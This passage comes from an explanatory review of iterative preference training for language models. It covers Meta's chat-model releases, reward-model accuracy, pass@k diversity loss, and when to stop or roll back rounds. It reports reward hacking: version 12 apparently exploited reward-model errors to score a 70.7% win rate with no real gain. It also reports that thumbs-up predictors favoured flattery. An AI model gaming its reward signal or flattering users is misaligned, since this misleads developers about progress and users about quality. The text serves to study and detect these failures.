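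Comparisons with a fixed opponent indicate how much the reward model overstated progress. Version 2 won 38.5% of human comparisons with GPT-4o, and version 7 won 46.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the human win rates of versions 3 to 7 together predict 45% for version 7, while the reward model's win rates predict 71%. The predictions differ partly because people are less consistent than a reward model, which pulls human win rates towards 50%. But anyone who read the reward model's win rates as human ones would have overestimated the gain against GPT-4o by a factor of more than four.

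After the launch, the team tested each version on randomly assigned users for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the existing one. They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged with the product. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Depth can rise because the least active users leave, so it is hard to interpret without breadth.

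The table shows the change in each measure with its 95% confidence interval, followed by the reward model's win rate for the new version over the previous one. Internal traffic is conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 49.7 | 52.2 |
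| 9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 43.7 | 70.7 |
| 13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| 15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 50.3 | 55.7 |

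Nie and colleagues summarise this as gains for seven of the eight versions, which is true of each measure separately. Six versions gained on both measures, and four of those had statistically significant gains on both. Changes other than new preference data also contributed. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole release did. In version 10 the model began to add images unprompted, which the team calls the main source of that version's gain.

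A test can show that one change caused a gain only if nothing else varies. The team met this condition when it compared two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and online DPO, from the same checkpoint and data. GRPO raised breadth by 1.5% more than online DPO.

### How reward models handled new conversations

A reward model can help judge a new generator only if it is accurate on conversations it has not seen. Nie and colleagues tested this by scoring each batch of human comparisons with the reward model from before that batch, then with one trained on that batch. The comparisons came from static chats, where annotators judged responses to finished conversations, and interactive chats, where they talked with the model themselves.

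| Batch (2024) | Static, before training on it (%) | Static, after (%) | Interactive, before (%) | Interactive, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the existing reward models were barely useful on new interactive chats. They did little better when tested on batches further in the future. The September model scored 55.8% to 57.5% on static chats from the three later batches and 50.0% to 51.3% on interactive ones.

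Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy on all the static data combined rose from 65.2% to 74.6% over the same period. Most of that rise comes from adding the later batches to the training data, so it does not show that reward models got better at predicting the labels in the next batch. Label noise lowers all these figures, but it cannot explain the jump of 12 points or more after a batch is added to the training data. Each new generator therefore needed new human labels.

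### Version 12

Version 12, which Nie and colleagues believe overfitted to user conversations, had the highest win rate of the eight on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. It was also the only version whose depth fell. The confidence interval for that fall nearly reaches zero, so it could be due to chance, given that there were 16 measurements. It is clearer that the reward model failed to predict engagement, because its best score on user traffic came with no detectable gain in engagement.

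Version 12's reported win rate of 70.7% should itself have raised doubts. The pointwise reward models in the experiment with three annotators agreed with unanimous labels on about 71% of pairs. If errors at that rate had been random, version 12 would have needed to win about 99% of real comparisons to score 70.7%. Even version 11, which did well, would have needed to win 89% to score 66.5%. Both versions probably raised their scores partly by exploiting the reward model's errors, and version 12 made little real improvement.

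The problem showed up in internal traffic, a separate source of conversations, but not in other scores based on user traffic. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly, gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%. Scores from models that predict whether a user will continue the chat or give a thumbs-up also rose from version 7 to version 12. These models had their own biases. For example, the thumbs-up predictions favored flattery because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was saying thank you and good night.

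Nie and colleagues are inconsistent about the 65% ceiling they then set for the reward model's win rate. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but they report 68.1% for version 14 (64.0% with the second reward model), and elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, but both exceeded 65% on user traffic, so a strict ceiling would have blocked them along with version 12.

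The gap between the two traffic sources distinguishes the versions better, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. A developer could treat a large gap as a reason to block a release and a high win rate as a reason to collect more human comparisons. They would need to test both thresholds on later versions.

### Recent prompts and older skills

In this project's reinforcement learning, each prompt is a conversation so far, and training changes only the next response. The earlier messages therefore include replies from whichever model was running at the time. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. Training on the recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to training on the older ones.

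For the same reason, a frozen test set becomes less representative as the model and its users change. Developers need a frozen set to compare versions and a recent one to measure how well the model does now. If a new version does better only on the recent set, it may have adapted to current traffic without improving overall.

Earlier messages can also pass on habits that a reward model doesn't reward. The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 after 120 training steps because the generator was copying the style of the conversation. Counting such features in the model's output catches this, but correcting the reward model does not.

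Results on benchmarks outside the training goal were mixed. Between versions 8 and 14, accuracy on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. HumanEval, another programming test, stayed at 76.2%, and MATH rose from 55.4% to 58.7%. The drop on MBPP may therefore reflect its format or style rather than a general decline in programming ability.

Comparing each version only with the last one can hide losses that accumulated earlier. By version 7, accuracy was already 19 points below that of the general Llama model of the same size on MBPP and 18 points below on MATH. Comparing each version with a frozen copy of the starting model reveals such losses.

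None of these tests measures whether users were better off. People may spend more time with a chatbot because it is useful or entertaining, but also because it flatters them or drags out a simple exchange. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one of the product's purposes but report no measure of it. A seven-day test is also too short to distinguish lasting value from novelty. A developer could measure benefit by asking users later whether the conversations helped and by following both test groups for months.

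### When single-attempt accuracy rises and other abilities fall

A round can do damage even when the labels are correct. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They labelled responses by comparing them with known answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, they compared fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two.

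Single-attempt accuracy, or *pass@1*, generally rose and then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. The further tests, on Mistral-7B, found losses elsewhere:

- **Variety.** All three methods reduced the variety of both correct and incorrect answers, by measures of wording, meaning and the equations used.
- **Transfer.** The researchers trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on harder algebra. Accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method. With DPO it rose, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened.
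- **New abilities.** Most of the problems that only the later models got right on their single attempt were already within reach of the first model, which solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts.

Wu and colleagues call this pattern *self-improvement reversal*, but two of their findings are weaker than the name suggests. They measure the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems as a share of accuracy on the easy ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the gap widens from 75% to 80% although the model has improved at both. Their test of new abilities is less meaningful for general knowledge than for mathematics and programming, because the general-knowledge questions are multiple-choice with five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer within 64 attempts.

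That test uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

Later studies of reinforcement learning with checked answers have found the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on a mathematics dataset. Between the fifth and last epochs, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from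 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the loss is concentrated in problems the starting model rarely solves. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training then gets no signal to preserve the rare solution, and updates from other problems can erase it. Zhou measures the damage by subtracting the frozen starting model's pass@256 from the trained model's.

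Researchers disagree about whether such training also adds abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The second result is stronger evidence of new abilities, because a problem can go from "unsolvable" to solvable by luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

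More rounds do not always hurt performance on other tasks. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on 8,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks outside the training domain rose from 46.0% to 51.4%. About four fifths of that gain came from two programming tests, and reading comprehension stayed flat. The evidence that many rounds reduce variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weaken other skills in general.

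### When gains peaked

The number of useful rounds differs widely between projects. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres with 200 new human comparisons per round. They discarded old pairs and used the latest model as the reference. They then had listeners compare recordings and converted the votes into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. They used an automatic transcription system to measure intelligibility.

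| Speech model | Elo rating | Characters transcribed wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1150 | 2.9 |
| DPO, round 1 | 1097 | 5.8 |
| DPO, round 2 | 1190 | 3.6 |
| DPO, round 3 | 1064 | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on automatic scores | 754 | 2.2 |

Speech from the model trained with reinforcement learning had the best automatic score, with the fewest transcription errors, but listeners rated it lowest because it had become monotonous.

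The second DPO round was the best. Shin and colleagues suggest that the chosen and rejected recordings later became too similar to be informative. They also write that the rating rose in round one, but round one's rating was below the starting model's. The ratings come from 596 votes by 27 people across nine systems, so each has a standard error of roughly 30 points. The fall from round two to round three is probably real, but round two's 40-point lead over the starting model could be due to chance.

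In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite short requests for an image generator, without changing the generator. Each round used 10,000 requests, and a vision-language model from the Qwen family compared the resulting images to produce the training labels. The researchers evaluated with GPT-4o instead, so the test did not simply repeat those labels. People preferred images from the rewritten requests to images from the originals 57.7% of the time on average, close to GPT-4o's 58.1%.

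The average win rate peaked in round six. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined while the match between image and prompt kept improving. Round seven was also the first to reuse prompts, because the earlier rounds had used all of the roughly 60,000 available. The decline may therefore come from repeated prompts rather than the number of rounds, and the researchers expect that more data would allow further gains.

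Tu and colleagues found that their model had nearly stopped improving at mathematics after three rounds. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for the next two rounds and to 1.2 for the sixth, and accuracy rose further. They did not report a run that stayed at 0.7, so some of the later improvement may have come from the extra rounds rather than the higher temperature. In the experiments on what to carry over between rounds, Wolf and colleagues also saw most of their gains in the first three rounds, while results in the model-merging study fell in the third round when the latest model served as the reference.

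Scores can also dip and recover. In results that Nan and colleagues averaged over three training runs per method, XPO's two AlpacaEval scores fell in round two and recovered in round three, while INPO's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.4% to 50.8% in round three. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds or at the first drop on one benchmark is therefore a poor rule.

### Stopping, rolling back or changing the data

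Rolling back means returning to an earlier model, and stopping means giving up on further rounds. A bad round is a reason for the first but not necessarily the second. Version 12 of Meta's chat model failed, and version 13 brought the largest gain in depth of any release. The pattern of results often suggests what to do next:

| Result after a round | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, human comparisons fall | Overoptimisation | Roll back, label the new responses, retrain the reward model and take a smaller step |
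| Scores rise on one source of prompts and fall on another | Overfitting to the first source | Roll back and broaden the prompts |
| Pass@1 rises, pass@64 falls | Loss of rare correct answers | Return to an earlier model if users or later rounds need variety, and train less on problems it already solves |
| Target improves, an outside skill falls | Forgetting, or a change of format | Check a second test of the skill, then replay older data |
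| No change larger than the noise | Uninformative pairs or too few labels | Change the prompts or the sampling before running another round |

A developer should set the thresholds before seeing the results, including how large a loss is acceptable in a skill the round did not target. Otherwise they can easily find one benchmark out of ten to justify a release. The test also has to be large enough to detect the smallest gain worth having. If a 2-point improvement in win rate would not justify the cost of a round, the test does not need the thousands of comparisons required to detect it.

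Choosing the best of several rounds also tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. If six versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will seem about 2.5 points better than average by chance. The developer can correct for this by choosing a version on one set of prompts and confirming the choice on another set not used in earlier decisions.

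A developer can reasonably stop when two successive rounds bring no gain on independent checks, even with new prompts and labels. Waiting for a second round allows for a temporary dip, and renewing the data rules out stale prompts or labels as the cause of a plateau. A serious safety failure or a clear loss in human comparisons should block a release. Rolling back then requires the earlier generators, reward models and datasets, because restoring only the weights would leave the faulty labels in place for the next round.
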